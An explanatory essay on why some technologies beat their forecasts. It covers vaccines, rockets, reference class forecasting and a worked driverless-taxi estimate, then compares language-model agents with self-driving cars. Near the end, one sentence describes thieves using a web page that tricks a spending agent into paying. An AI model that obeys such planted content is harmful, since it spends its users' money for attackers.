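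In the serial-work formula, the money allowed part of the work in S to be done in parallel. But regulators still wanted about two months of safety monitoring after the second dose, and the large trials had to continue until enough participants caught the disease. If 15,000 people receive a placebo and the researchers need 150 of them to fall ill, this takes one month if 1% catch the disease each month, but ten months if only 0.1% do. The pandemic therefore made the trials faster, though in the spring of 2020 nobody knew whether it would still be spreading where the trials took place.

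Most US government spending on the successful mRNA vaccines, made by Moderna and by Pfizer and its German partner BioNTech, went to buying doses. mRNA is a molecule that carries instructions for making a protein. Health Policy Watch's *U.S. Government Invested $31.9 Billion in mRNA Vaccine Research and Procurement* reports that after the pandemic began, $29.2 billion went to purchases, $2.2 billion to clinical trials and only $108 million to manufacturing and research. Some of those purchases came long after the vaccines were ready and can't have sped up their arrival, but the early orders helped because companies knew they would have a buyer.

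The research was cheap partly because much of it had already been done. *US public investment in development of mRNA covid-19 vaccines* (2023) traces the vaccines to four earlier innovations, which were ways of making and modifying mRNA, the fatty particles that carry it into cells, the structure of the virus's spike protein, and methods for using mRNA in vaccines. The US government had spent at least $337 million on directly relevant work before the pandemic. *Nurturing Deep Tech to Solve Social Problems* notes that Moderna and BioNTech had each spent about a decade developing mRNA medicines without bringing one to market, so an observer in 2019 could reasonably have listed mRNA among the heavily funded technologies that were late.

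Money and experience didn't guarantee success. Merck, which has a long record of developing vaccines, based one COVID-19 candidate on its Ebola vaccine and another on a measles vaccine. It abandoned both in January 2021 because they produced weaker immune responses than infection or rival vaccines did. *Merck ends development of two COVID-19 vaccines after weak trial results* (Griffin, 2021) describes Merck's approach as more traditional than its rivals'. Operation Warp Speed had funded six vaccines of several types, and regulators had authorised two of them by the end of January 2021.

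Large-scale production was harder than the first launch, as it was with driverless cars. The programme aimed for 300 million doses, the first of them by January 2021. The first doses came early, but by 31 January companies had released only 63.7 million. GAO found shortages of factory space, trained staff and chemicals, and some supplies that used to arrive within a week were taking four to 12 weeks. Production was still much faster than McDonnell and colleagues had expected. They thought that making enough vaccine for the world's 50 million medical workers would probably take more than a year after approval. Within two months, the two vaccines authorised in America had yielded enough for nearly 32 million people.

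### Falcon 9 and Starship

SpaceX has had both a major success and a long delay. Its Falcon 9 rocket had flown 46 times by the start of 2018, after eight years in service, and 582 times by the start of 2026. Brooks cites growth of 38% a year, but that is growth in the cumulative total, which would have grown by 9% a year even if the rocket had flown only as often in the second eight years as in the first. Still, by the start of 2026 the rocket was flying more than three times a week, and a typical booster (the large first stage) flew over 20 times.

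Falcon 9 astonished Brooks, though he had made no prediction about it. He did make some predictions about its successor, the much larger Starship. In 2018 SpaceX was saying that it would land cargo on Mars by 2022. Brooks doubled the time allowed and said it would happen no earlier than 2026, and he now considers even that far too optimistic.

Starship's parts have been in development since 2012. By January 2026 Starship had made 11 test flights, none of which had put anything into orbit. Brooks counts six of them as successful by their own goals. In November 2024 SpaceX's president said she would not be surprised by 400 Starship launches within four years. Brooks counts no launches towards that total because he includes only flights to orbit, a condition she hadn't stated. Including the 2025 test flights would make little difference, as SpaceX would still need to launch more than twice a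 week for the next three years.

The difference between the two rockets may come from their designs, since the company's skill and money can't explain it. Falcon 9 throws away its upper stage and recovers only the booster. SpaceX could therefore sell launches while it was still learning to land boosters, because a failed landing didn't affect a customer whose satellite was already on its way. Starship is meant to bring both stages back, so its upper stage has to carry landing engines and fuel to orbit. For a Moon landing, it also has to refuel in orbit from a dozen or more other Starships. Falcon 9 also had a guaranteed customer in SpaceX itself, which has used about half of the rocket's launches, mostly to build its Starlink satellite internet network.

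### What the fast cases had in common

Five features seem to distinguish the technologies that beat their forecasts from those that ran late. Each has at least one awkward exception.

Most of the fast technologies started their rapid growth from **a design that already worked**. Solar panels had powered a satellite in 1958, and Falcon 9 had been flying for eight years. Driverless cars, fusion plants and Starship were still under development when their makers promised dates. But Merck based its COVID-19 vaccines on proven ones and failed, while Moderna and BioNTech had never sold a product before theirs. Nuclear power has worked commercially since the 1950s but has become more expensive.

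Making many identical units gives a manufacturer many chances to find a cheaper method. A factory can change how it makes solar panels and see the effect within days, but a company that builds one cellulosic ethanol plant every few years learns slowly. High volume does less to lower the cost of petrol, which refineries make in vast quantities, because that cost mostly follows the price of oil. Waymo's thousands of cars run the same software, but most of the difficulty comes from the streets they drive on, which all differ.

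**Early buyers who accept an imperfect product** can pay for its improvement. Satellite builders bought solar cells at very high prices because they had few other ways to get power in orbit. Vaccines are an exception among the fast cases. Governments ordered them early, but regulators would not release them until large trials had shown that they worked. Among the slow cases, some diners were willing to pay for imperfect cultured meat, and cellulosic ethanol had a guaranteed market, but neither has reached a large scale.

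**A fast and clear test of success** shortens each round of work. Engineers can measure a solar panel's output in seconds, and they know within minutes whether a rocket has reached orbit. A driverless car may need to drive hundreds of millions of miles to prove that fatal crashes are rare. But fast tests don't guarantee early deployment. They can simply reveal failures sooner, as they often have for Starship, and fusion power is still years away even though each laser shot at the National Ignition Facility takes a fraction of a second.

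Technologies may also spread faster if they **depend on few other institutions**. SpaceX can launch its own satellites on its own rocket, whereas a driverless taxi company needs permission from regulators and has to share the streets. Covid-19 vaccines are a clear exception. They depended on regulators, hospitals, suppliers and several government departments, but all of these wanted the vaccines soon, which may matter more than how many institutions are involved. GAO reports that officials sped up visas for foreign technicians, gave vaccine makers priority on supply contracts and arranged to lend 16 defence staff to two factories for quality control.

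This comparison was made after the results were known, which makes it easy to find features that fit. Solar panels, batteries, Covid-19 vaccines and Falcon 9 were fast, while driverless cars, cultured meat, cellulosic ethanol, fusion and Starship have been slow. A feature assigned to these nine cases by coin toss would have a 9% chance of sorting at least seven correctly. Somebody who tried 20 such features would have an 85% chance of finding at least one that did this well. The five features here are more plausible than coin tosses, but a fair test would use them to rate technologies now, before anyone knows which will be late.

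## How can a forecaster turn past cases into a dated probability?

A forecaster can turn past cases into a dated probability by defining the event, finding similar cases, discounting the developer's own date, splitting the path into stages, fitting a growth curve if the product is already on sale, imagining that the forecast proved wrong, and updating as news comes in. A real question about driverless taxis shows how these steps work and where they go wrong.

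In mid-2025 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked experts, superforecasters and the public what percentage of American ride-hailing trips would be in vehicles at SAE Level 4 or above in 2027 and in 2030. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports their median answers. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster and co-author of the paper, explains his own answer in FRI's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*.

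| Forecaster | 2027 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts in AI, economics and policy | 7.3% | 20% |
| Superforecasters | 2% | 8% |
| General public | 5% | 12% |
| Dan Mayland | 2.2% | 17.3% |

### Defining the event

Mayland first checked what the organisers meant by ride-hailing, whether SAE was likely to change its definition of Level 4, and whether Tesla, Uber and Lyft would publish figures as clear as Waymo's. The question resolves based on companies' financial reports or, if those aren't good enough, the judgement of FRI and at least three outside specialists.

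"In 2030" could still mean the share over the whole year or the share at the end of it. If driverless rides double every year, the rate in late December is nearly 40% higher than the year's average. Mayland's figures fit the end of the year, so the calculations below use December.

The share also depends on the total number of trips, which nobody publishes. FRI estimated 13.6 million rides a day in 2024, using public data that included Uber and Lyft's combined market share of over 99%. That estimate may be too high, because Lyft reported 828 million rides that year, or about 2.3 million a day, and had roughly a quarter of the market by customer spending. If it also had a quarter of the rides, the total was about 9 million a day, and every share in this example should be about 50% larger. The calculations below use FRI's total because the forecasters saw it.

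Many published forecasts are much vaguer. The World Economic Forum (2025) expects driverless taxis "in large numbers across 40 to 80 cities globally" by 2035. Without a definition of "large numbers", people could still disagree in 2036 about whether the forecast was right.

### The planning fallacy and reference class forecasting

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky called people's tendency to underestimate how long their own projects will take, even when they know that similar projects ran late, the "planning fallacy". In a 1994 study, Buehler, Griffin and Ross asked psychology students when they would finish their theses. The students predicted 34 days on average, or 49 if everything went as badly as it possibly could. They took 55 or 56 days on average, and fewer than a third finished by their predicted date.

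Kahneman made the same mistake in the 1970s, when he was on a team writing a school textbook. Each member estimated that the book would take another 18 to 30 months. Kahneman then asked one of them, a curriculum expert, how similar teams had done. The expert said that about 40% had never finished and that the rest had taken seven to ten years. He had known this when he gave the same sort of estimate as everybody else. The team took eight more years to finish the book.

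Kahneman and Tversky distinguished two ways of estimating how long a project will take. With the inside view, people imagine the steps of their own project and add up the time. With the outside view, they ask how long similar projects took. Few people think of an illness or a lost supplier when they list the steps, but the time past projects took already includes such delays.

Bent Flyvbjerg, an expert on large projects, turned the outside view into a procedure called reference class forecasting. The forecaster collects similar past projects, works out how far each one missed its estimate, and adjusts the new estimate by the same proportions. Flyvbjerg and his colleagues had found that 258 transport projects cost an average of 28% more than planned, and rail projects 45% more. From 2004 the British government told planners to raise their estimates accordingly. Rail planners had to add 40%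 for an even chance of staying within budget, or 57% for an 80% chance.

The first estimate to use this method was for a tram line in Edinburgh. It raised the basic cost from £255 million to £400 million, which was supposed to have an 80% chance of being enough. The line that opened in 2014, over much of the same route, cost £776 million. One failure doesn't discredit an 80% forecast, and the adjustment was in the right direction. Batselier and Vanhoucke (2016) tested the method on 56 projects, mostly in construction, and found that it predicted both cost and duration better than the standard alternatives. It worked best when the past projects closely resembled the new one.

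### Choosing a reference class

Waymo plans to have 20,000 cars by the end of 2027. This matters for the FRI question because that many cars, each as busy as Waymo's were in June 2026, would provide about 2.6% of American rides. A forecaster could use several sets of past cases to make a starting estimate of the probability that Waymo will meet its target.

| Reference class | Share that came true on time |
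|---|---|
| Self-driving promises in the earlier table whose dates have passed | 0 of 10 |
| Public predictions about cultured meat that had resolved by 2021 | 9 of 84, or 11% |
| Design and technology projects on Kickstarter | About 25% |

A record of 0 successes in 10 cases does not mean the chance is zero. Laplace's rule, a common correction, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, which gives 1 in 12, or about 8%. The three classes therefore suggest a probability between 8% and 25%.

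One objection to reference class forecasting is that people can choose whichever class gives the answer they want. Murphy and colleagues quote panellists who reasoned from different classes. One sceptic wrote that self-driving was "absolutely notorious historically for overpromising". An optimist in effect chose a different class, technologies that improve very rapidly once people start using them. Both are right about some past cases. Somebody who thinks Waymo's remaining problem is manufacturing could choose a third class, production targets for products that already worked. Tesla's Model 3, for example, reached its target of 5,000 cars a week about six months late.

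The usual reply is to use several classes, choose them before working out what each implies, and publish the whole range. A reader who sees "8% to 25%, depending on the comparison" can tell how much the answer depends on the choice of class. This helps, but the choice is still subjective, since a sceptic could pick five classes of failed transport projects and publish the range they give. The classes in the table also lean towards failure, because people pay more attention to technologies that disappoint. Most of the cases involve products that did not yet exist, whereas Waymo already has a product and needs to expand it. A forecaster could therefore reasonably start near the top of the range.

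### Discounting the company's own date

A forecaster can also use past delays to make a company's date more realistic. The simplest way is to multiply the time the company allows by the ratio of actual to promised time in earlier cases. For a first driverless taxi service, that ratio ranged from 1.2 for Urmson's promise to nearly four for Uber's. If Ford's promise is counted as the slowest of the six, since Ford never launched, the median ratio lies between 2.2 and a little over three.

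In late October 2026, Waymo's target date for 20,000 cars was 14 months away. Multiplying those 14 months by 2.2 gives 31 months, or May 2029, and multiplying by three gives 42 months, or April 2030. The most favourable ratio, 1.2, gives March 2028.

These dates may be too pessimistic, since making more of a working car is usually easier than inventing one. But Waymo's expansion has had trouble too. Waymo would have had to double its fleet in the last two months of 2026 to meet its reported year-end target.

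Multiplying by a ratio works badly when a company keeps renewing a short deadline. Musk's promises of full self-driving were usually about a year away, and doubling a year gives two years, no matter how many times he has missed. The forecaster should instead ignore the latest promise and count the years that passed after the first promise without the event happening.

### Multiplying stages

Splitting a forecast into stages can expose obstacles that a single overall guess would miss. For driverless cars to provide 2.2% of rides by December 2027, somebody has to run about 17,000 of them at Waymo's present number of rides per car. If Waymo does it alone, four things have to happen:

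1. Its suppliers deliver about 13,000 more cars.
2. Regulators let it use them in enough places.
3. Passengers keep the larger fleet as busy as the present one.
4. No accident or fault stops the service for long.

Suppose a plan has four steps, each with an 80% chance of success. The chance that all four succeed is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 41%. People who judge a plan by its individual steps tend to overlook this.

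The calculation is correct only if each 80% is the chance of that stage given that the earlier ones have succeeded. In practice people often judge each stage separately, though the same things affect several of them. Suppose there is a 75% chance that Waymo's system is ready for rapid expansion, in which case each stage has a 95% chance. If it isn't ready, each has a 35% chance. Each stage still has an 80% chance overall (0.75 × 0.95 + 0.25 × 0.35), but the chance of all four is now

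0.75 × 0.95⁴ + 0.25 × 0.35⁴ ≈ 61%.

The four stages and their individual probabilities are unchanged, but success at one stage is now evidence that the others will succeed.

A list of stages can also leave out other ways to succeed. If Waymo falls short, Tesla or Zoox might supply the missing rides. If two companies each had an independent 41% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 65%. A forecaster who multiplied the stages of GM's plan in 2018 might have been right about GM but badly wrong about driverless taxis in general.

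Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and reasoning, calls this kind of error the multiple-stage fallacy. His example is an August 2015 article by the election forecaster Nate Silver, who listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. A 50% chance at each stage implied an overall chance of about 2%. Trump won the nomination. Surviving the early stages would be a good reason to raise his chances in the later ones.

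The essay *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* uses the same method on a larger scale. It multiplies ten probabilities, ranging from 16% to 95%, and gets 0.4%. The essay describes each probability as conditional on success at the previous steps. That is the right approach, but it is hard to imagine nine successes vividly enough to estimate the tenth. Small errors also compound. If the correct probability for each of ten stages is 80% and the forecaster uses 70%, the result falls from 11% to 3%.

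The number of stages can also affect the answer. Four stages at 80% each give an overall probability of 41%, but if the forecaster splits each stage in two and assigns 80% to every half, the result falls to 17%. Each half would need about 89% to keep the total at 41%. The forecaster can check the result by estimating the probability of the whole event directly from a reference class. If the two estimates are far apart, at least one contains a mistake, and the forecaster should look for it before averaging them.

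### Fitting a growth curve

Once a product is on sale, its sales are usually better evidence than promises about it. A forecaster can use a growth curve to predict how quickly sales will rise, and an experience curve to predict costs.

FRI started with Waymo's report of more than 250,000 paid rides a week in April 2025, or about 36,000 a day. Dividing the daily figure by 13.6 million gives 0.265%, which FRI rounded to 0.27% and dated to the last quarter of 2024. Mayland read about how other technologies had spread and concluded that driverless taxis were near the start of the steep part of their growth. He took yearly doubling as his central assumption, based on Waymo's figures and a Goldman Sachs analysis.

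| Late in | Share if it doubles every year | Share with no growth in 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 0.27% | 0.27% |
| 2025 | 0.54% | 0.54% |
| 2026 | 1.08% | 1.08% |
| 2027 | 2.16% | 1.08% |
| 2028 | 4.32% | 2.16% |
| 2029 | 8.64% | 4.32% |
| 2030 | 17.28% | 8.64% |

A single year without growth, whenever it comes, halves the 2030 figure because it removes one of the six doublings. Mayland likewise says that such a year would change his forecast dramatically. Correcting the misdated baseline by counting the doublings from April 2025, when Waymo reported the rides, also lowers the December 2030 figure, from 17.3% to about 13.5%.

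The experts' median of 7.3% for 2027 implies much faster growth. It is 27 times the baseline, so the share would have to triple every year for three years. Reaching 7.3% would also take about 56,000 cars at Waymo's current number of rides per car, nearly three times what the company hopes to have by then.

So far, growth has been slower than either forecast. Waymo gave about 500,000 rides a week in June 2026, which is 0.53% of FRI's total. On Mayland's path, the share would have been about 0.76% by then. Rides had doubled in 14 months, not 12.

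The best recent count covers only California, where Hubbard puts Waymo's September rides at about 357,000 a week. In June, California had about 315,000 of Waymo's 500,000 weekly rides nationwide, or 63%. If its share was the same in September, the national total was about 570,000 a week. If its share of rides had fallen to its share of Waymo's cars, a little over half, the total was about 660,000. A total of about 600,000 would be 0.63% of American rides. Tesla's and Zoox's services are too small to change that percentage much.

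Where the share goes next depends heavily on the growth rate.

| From September 2026 | December 2027 | December 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Rides grow 50% a year, as in California | 1.0% | 3.5% |
| No growth for a year, then doubling every year | 0.7% | 6.0% |
| Rides double every 14 months, as they did nationally | 1.3% | 7.9% |
| Rides double every year | 1.5% | 12% |
| Rides triple every year, as they did from 2024 to 2025 | 2.5% | 67% |

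Mayland's 2.2% for 2027 now looks too high, though much less so than the experts' 7.3%. His 17.3% for 2030 would require driverless rides to grow about 2.2-fold every year. The superforecasters' 8% almost exactly matches the recent national trend. These figures assume that the total number of rides stays at 13.6 million a day. If cheap driverless taxis attracted new customers, the total would grow, and the driverless share would rise more slowly than the number of driverless rides.

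A short record can easily give a misleading growth rate. Waymo's weekly rides in California peaked at 330,400 in April 2026, averaged around 288,000 in July and August, and then rose to 357,000 in September. The increase from April to September is equivalent to about 20% a year, but September's rides were 50% higher than a year earlier. If the percentage increase from the summer average to September were repeated every month, rides would multiply thirteenfold in a year. Hubbard warns that even the yearly comparisons need care, because protests in Los Angeles reduced rides in the summer of 2025.

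No share can keep doubling for ever. One panellist noted that Waymo's rides had grown about 8.5-fold in the year to March 2025. At that rate, driverless cars would provide more than all American ride-hailing trips by the spring of 2028. Forecasters therefore often use an S-curve, in which growth slows as the share nears a ceiling. On the simplest version, the logistic curve, the quantity that grows by a fixed factor each year is

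share / (ceiling − share).

If that quantity doubles yearly from Mayland's baseline and the ceiling is 100%, the share in 2030 is 14.8%. If driverless taxis can never serve more than a quarter of the market, perhaps because of snow or local opposition, the 2030 share is 10.3%. But the shares in 2027 are 2.1% and 2.0%, so a forecaster can learn almost nothing about the ceiling from early sales. The forecaster has to estimate it from other evidence, such as whether the cars work in Boston in January.

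Another panellist forecast cars instead of rides. Starting from 1,500 cars and a plan for 3,500 by 2026, this forecaster assumed the fleet would multiply by 2.3 each year, reaching 8,200 cars at the end of 2027 and 104,000 at the end of 2030. At about 24 rides per car per day, Waymo alone would have 1.4% of the market in 2027 and 18% in 2030. The fleet reached 3,500, but each car completes only about 18 rides a day. Counting cars and rides separately makes this kind of error easier to find.

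### Imagining the forecast was wrong

Before settling on a number, Mayland did a pre-mortem. He imagined that his forecast had turned out too low, then that it had turned out too high, and asked what the most likely explanation would be in each case.

He thought that if his forecast was too low, regulators had probably been lenient and Musk had turned many existing Teslas into driverless taxis. A million privately owned cars giving one ride a day each would provide 7.4% of American rides, enough by themselves to meet the experts' forecast for 2027. If his forecast was too high, the most likely reason was an accident followed by a regulatory backlash.

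Neither has quite happened, but events have been closer to the second. California banned Waymo from freeways in November 2026, and Tesla has not turned its customers' cars into taxis. Mayland compares AI's capabilities to a battery that charges faster than it can discharge. He thinks he gave a lower figure for 2027 than the experts because he put more weight on regulation and physical barriers.

A pre-mortem can also reveal causes unrelated to the cars. Hong reports losses at the Alphabet division containing Waymo, so rides could stop doubling because Alphabet decides to spend less, even if the cars keep improving and passengers keep requesting rides.

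### From growth paths to a probability

The forecaster turns the growth paths into a probability by deciding how likely each one is. For example, the five rows of the last table could get weights of 25%, 20%, 25%, 20% and 10%, from top to bottom. The chance that driverless cars provide at least 10% of rides in December 2030 would then be the combined weight of the last two rows, or 30%. The chance of at least 5% in that month would be 75%. The chance of at least 2% in December 2027 would be only 10%.

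These weights are judgements, and somebody who expects Tesla to succeed would choose different ones. Writing them down lets other people see where they disagree. The five paths don't cover every outcome, so a careful forecaster would reserve a few percentage points for others, such as a nationwide ban.

Most experts on the panel were very unsure of their own forecasts. The median expert's central estimate for 2030 was 20%, with a one-in-four chance that the share would be below 8% and a one-in-four chance that it would be above 35%. The experts also disagreed with one another. A quarter of them had a central estimate of 10% or less, and another quarter had one of 40% or more. Quoting only the median of 20% leaves out both the experts' own uncertainty and their disagreement.

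The forecaster should then revise the figure as new counts come in. Suppose Waymo reaches a million rides a week in June 2027, and a count that high is three times as likely if the share is going to reach 10% by 2030 as it is otherwise. Multiplying the earlier odds of 30 to 70 by three gives 90 to 70, a probability of 56%. It helps to decide in advance how each possible count would change the forecast, because people can later explain almost any number as what they expected.

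### A model that puts driverless taxis in 2081

In *A Comprehensive Mathematical and System-Level Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Timelines*, published at the very end of 2024, Paul Perrone tries to calculate deployment dates from engineering requirements. Perrone runs a company that develops self-driving vehicles. His model puts full revenue service for driverless taxis in 2051 and broad adoption in 2081. For self-driving trucks on highways, the dates are 2138 and 2253.

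The total time is

T = max(0.7R, C) + 0.3R + Q + P

R is the years of driving needed to find and fix enough faults, C is the years until computers in cars are fast enough, Q is the time for a final test without failures, and P is the time for production and approval. The model assumes that 70% of the driving can happen while the computers improve and that the other 30% has to wait until they are ready. For broad adoption of driverless taxis, R is 50.9 years, C is 21.0, Q is 0.8 and P is 5. C adds no delay because 70% of the driving takes 35.6 years, which is longer than the computers need, so the total is R + Q + P, or 56.7 years from 2024.

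R comes from a formula that engineers use to describe how machines become more reliable during testing:

miles needed = (α × s / λ)^(1/β)

Here α sets the initial failure rate (Perrone uses 0.0001), s is the number of deaths in a typical fatal crash (2), λ is the target rate (one in 100 million miles) and β describes how quickly driving reduces failures (0.4). The result is 20,000 to the power of 2.5, or 57 billion miles. At a billion real and simulated miles a year, this takes 57 years. Perrone reduces that by a tenth because taxis need to handle somewhat fewer situations than private cars.

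C depends on how many moving objects a car has to consider. The model assumes 55 objects, and that each additional object doubles the computing needed. Even with shortcuts that remove 99% of the work, the car needs 340 times the computing power of a typical 2024 car computer. If that power doubles every two and a half years, reaching the required level will take 21 years.

Perrone calls the results rough estimates and publishes every input, so anyone can recalculate them. Changing the inputs greatly changes the date for taxis.

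| Change | Year of broad adoption |
|---|---|
| None | 2081 |
| One death per fatal crash instead of two | 2053 |
| Test mileage grows 20% a year instead of staying the same | 2050 |
| β is 0.5 instead of 0.4 | 2051 |
| β is 0.5 and there are 46 objects instead of 55 | 2030 |
| β is 0.3 instead of 0.4 | About 197,000 |

The paper gives 0.3 to 0.5 as a plausible range for β but doesn't estimate it from any company's test results. Because β is in the exponent, a small error in it greatly changes the required mileage. The prediction for trucks also depends heavily on an assumed number. It is so late mainly because Perrone assumes five deaths in a typical fatal truck crash, which multiplies the required miles by 56 compared with assuming one death. He doubts this prediction and says the model may be too conservative.

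Some of the paper's assumptions are also hard to reconcile with one another or with existing services. The paper defines broad adoption as less than one failure per billion hours, but its calculation uses one per 100 million miles, which is roughly 250 times less strict at city speeds. Waymo's cars already drive through dense traffic without the hundreds of times more computing power that the paper assumes is necessary, presumably because they don't need to consider every combination of what 55 objects might do.

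Waymo's existing service doesn't strictly refute the 2051 date, because Perrone doesn't count it as full revenue service. He requires "minimal to no" remote intervention in normal conditions, and points to Waymo's remote staff, limited operating domain and need for city-by-city permission. Brooks gives a similar reason for not marking his own taxi prediction wrong. But Perrone sets no number for "minimal", so it's unclear whether help once every 206 miles would qualify.

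The model also gives single dates without probabilities. A forecaster could produce probabilities by giving each input a range and running the calculation thousands of times. But varying only β, between 0.3 and 0.5, would spread the dates for taxis from the middle of this century to long after any useful planning date. Estimating β from the published crash records of a real fleet would be the most useful improvement.

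## In what ways are language models like self-driving cars, and in what ways not?

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write text and computer code in response to requests. An agent is a language model that also operates software, so it can carry out tasks with many steps, such as booking a trip. A year's spending on AI infrastructure exceeds all disclosed investment in self-driving since 2010. Some people who followed self-driving cars expect a similar wait before agents can work without supervision.

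### The case for a long wait

The journalist Timothy B. Lee wrote in *What if AI timelines are too aggressive?* (January 2025) that the mood in the AI industry felt a lot like the mood in the self-driving industry in 2018. He recalls his excitement at Waymo's minivan deal with Fiat Chrysler, when he believed large-scale service was close.

In October 2025, Karpathy, the former head of Tesla's self-driving work, told Patel that the industry was wrong to talk about the "year of agents" and should expect a decade of them. He used coding agents every day and found them impressive. But he said that, judged as employees or interns, they weren't intelligent enough, couldn't operate a computer properly and didn't remember what people told them.

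Karpathy thinks engineers can solve these problems. His estimate of ten years is an intuition, formed over about 15 years of watching predictions about AI succeed or fail. Earlier in his career, at OpenAI, he worked on an agent that was meant to use web pages with a keyboard and mouse. It learned by trial and error, but random clicking so rarely achieved anything that it had almost nothing to learn from. Developers now build such agents on top of language models. More money for the original project would probably have achieved little, because useful language models had to be invented first.

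### Replies, and what has happened since

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, replied that a decade "seems like an eternity". In *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, he agreed that 2025 was too early to be the year of the agent but suggested 2026, with much larger effects in the two years after. He thought that agents outside coding mainly lacked background information and the ability to handle certain details of computer use, and that developers could fix much of this quickly if they tried. He would find ten years less unreasonable as a forecast for AI that can do any job.

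Agents have since become a good deal better at using computers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model of that name scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, taking roughly 40 minutes per task. Its predecessor scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. Karpathy's statement that agents can't use computers is out of date, but an employee who failed more than a quarter of such tasks would still need supervision.

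Mowshowitz's main objection is that Karpathy expects AI to keep improving at about its past rate. Mowshowitz expects progress to speed up, partly because AI now helps with the research. Some evidence for this comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR estimated capabilities at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times.

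If Karpathy was right about the amount of work left, and all of it sped up equally, ten years of work would take five. Dependable agents would then arrive in late 2030, or between early 2029 and mid-2033 across METR's range. But METR's estimate covers one company and measures general capability, which can improve faster than dependability. Outsiders also can't check much of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

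Lee's comparison is harder to test because it is about mood. Language models already have far more paying customers than self-driving cars had in 2018, so the two industries were not at the same stage. But it is too early to rule out disappointment. Ford and Volkswagen closed Argo in October 2022, more than four years after the minivan announcement, and Lee wrote less than two years ago.

### The deployment threshold

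The biggest difference between the two technologies is how reliable they have to be before people can profitably use them. Let V be the value of a success, L the cost of an error, c the cost of using the system once, and p the share of attempts that succeed. Deployment pays on average when

pV − (1 − p)L − c > 0, or p > (L + c) / (V + L).

V is the gain over what people would do otherwise. If success is worth $10 and each use costs $1, the threshold depends on the cost of an error as follows.

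| Cost of an error | Success rate needed | Errors allowed per 10,000 uses |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | 55% | 4,500 |
| $100 | 92% | 818 |
| $1,000 | 99.1% | 89 |
| $10,000 | 99.9% | 9 |

When an error costs much more than a success is worth, making errors ten times as expensive raises the required reliability by about one nine. If Karpathy is right that each nine takes the same amount of work, a use where errors cost $10,000 could arrive years after one where they cost $100, even though both rely on the same model.

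A driverless taxi is near the far end of this scale. Suppose a ride brings in $5 more than it costs to provide, and a serious crash costs $10 million. The service makes money only if fewer than about one ride in 2 million ends in such a crash. A company could not usefully launch a taxi service that completed only 99% of rides safely, whereas a language model that is right 60% of the time is already worth using for the job in the top row.

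### When something catches the errors first

A check lowers the threshold, because an error that someone catches in time wastes only the cost of the attempt. If a check costs k and catches a share d of errors, the threshold becomes

p > ((1 − d)L + c + k) / (V + (1 − d)L).

Suppose that an automatic test costs 10 cents and a person's review costs $5, and that each catches 99% of errors.

| Cost of an uncaught error | No check | Automatic test | Person |
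|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 55% | 12% | 60% |
| $100 | 92% | 19% | 64% |
| $1,000 | 99.1% | 56% | 80% |
| $10,000 | 99.9% | 92% | 96% |

Human review makes the first use less worthwhile, because review costs more than the errors would. If review cost $9 or more, no model could be good enough, because a success would be worth no more than the cost of producing and checking it. This can easily happen when checking an answer means redoing the work.

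The catch rate matters even more when errors are very expensive. If each error costs $10,000 and the person catches only 90% of them, the threshold rises from 96% to 99.6%. People may also become less careful as the model improves. A reviewer who finds an error in every fifth document will read the next one closely, but one who has seen 500 good documents in a row may not. Safety drivers in test cars had the same problem.

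Software is unusually easy to check, because developers can run a program and see whether it passes its tests. Tests catch only the faults that somebody thought to test for, but a coding agent can run them hundreds of times and correct its work before a person sees it. A driverless car on the road can't try a left turn ten times and keep the best one.

### Where particular uses fall

The figures in the next table are invented, but they show how much the threshold can differ between uses. The cost of an error is an average over all errors, most of which are much less serious than the worst.

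| Use | Value of a success | Average cost of an error | Cost per use | Success rate needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, with tests that catch most faults | $50 | $20 | $2 | 31% |
| Drafting an email that the sender reads first | $5 | $5 | $0.10 | 51% |
| Answering a customer's question | $5 | $50 | $0.50 | 92% |
| Writing a legal filing that nobody checks | $500 | $20,000 | $5 | 97.6% |
| Spending a user's money unattended | $20 | $2,000 | $1 | 99.1% |
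| Giving medical advice that a patient follows without seeing a doctor | $50 | $100,000 | $1 | 99.95% |

In customer service, a mistake usually leads to a refund or an annoyed customer, and the company can pass difficult cases to its staff. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger about C$800 because its chatbot had given wrong information about a discount. An airline could afford many such payments if the chatbot saved it enough in wages.

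The accuracy an AI agent needs for legal work depends heavily on whether a lawyer checks its output. In 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for submitting a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. If a lawyer's review costs $100 and catches 99% of errors, the threshold in the table falls from 97.6% to 44%. *APEX Benchmarks*, from Mercor, a company that employs professionals to test AI, reports a score of 75.5% for the best agent on long tasks in corporate law, investment banking and consulting. On these assumptions, that would be good enough if a lawyer reads everything, but far below the 97.6% needed without review.

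Checking helps much less with medical advice. Even if a doctor reviewed each answer for $40 and caught 99% of the errors, the model would need to be right 99.1% of the time, because the errors the doctor missed would still be very expensive. A narrower service would be easier to justify, much like a car with a limited operating domain. For example, it could explain a test result and refer anything unusual to a doctor.

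Another problem with agents that spend money is that other people can profit from their mistakes. A thief who finds a web page that tricks an agent into paying will keep using it, so the success rate in ordinary tests will be too high. Users can reduce L by setting a spending limit or requiring approval for large purchases, though each approval takes time.

### Other differences from cars

**Language models cost much less to distribute.** Waymo needs cars, depots and detailed maps for each new area. OpenAI planned to give GPT-6 Astra to all its paying ChatGPT users within days of launch. Forecasters should therefore expect a much shorter gap between a usable model and large-scale use. But when millions of people use the same model, a new error can reach them all on the same day, much as Waymo's cars all got stuck in the San Francisco power cut.

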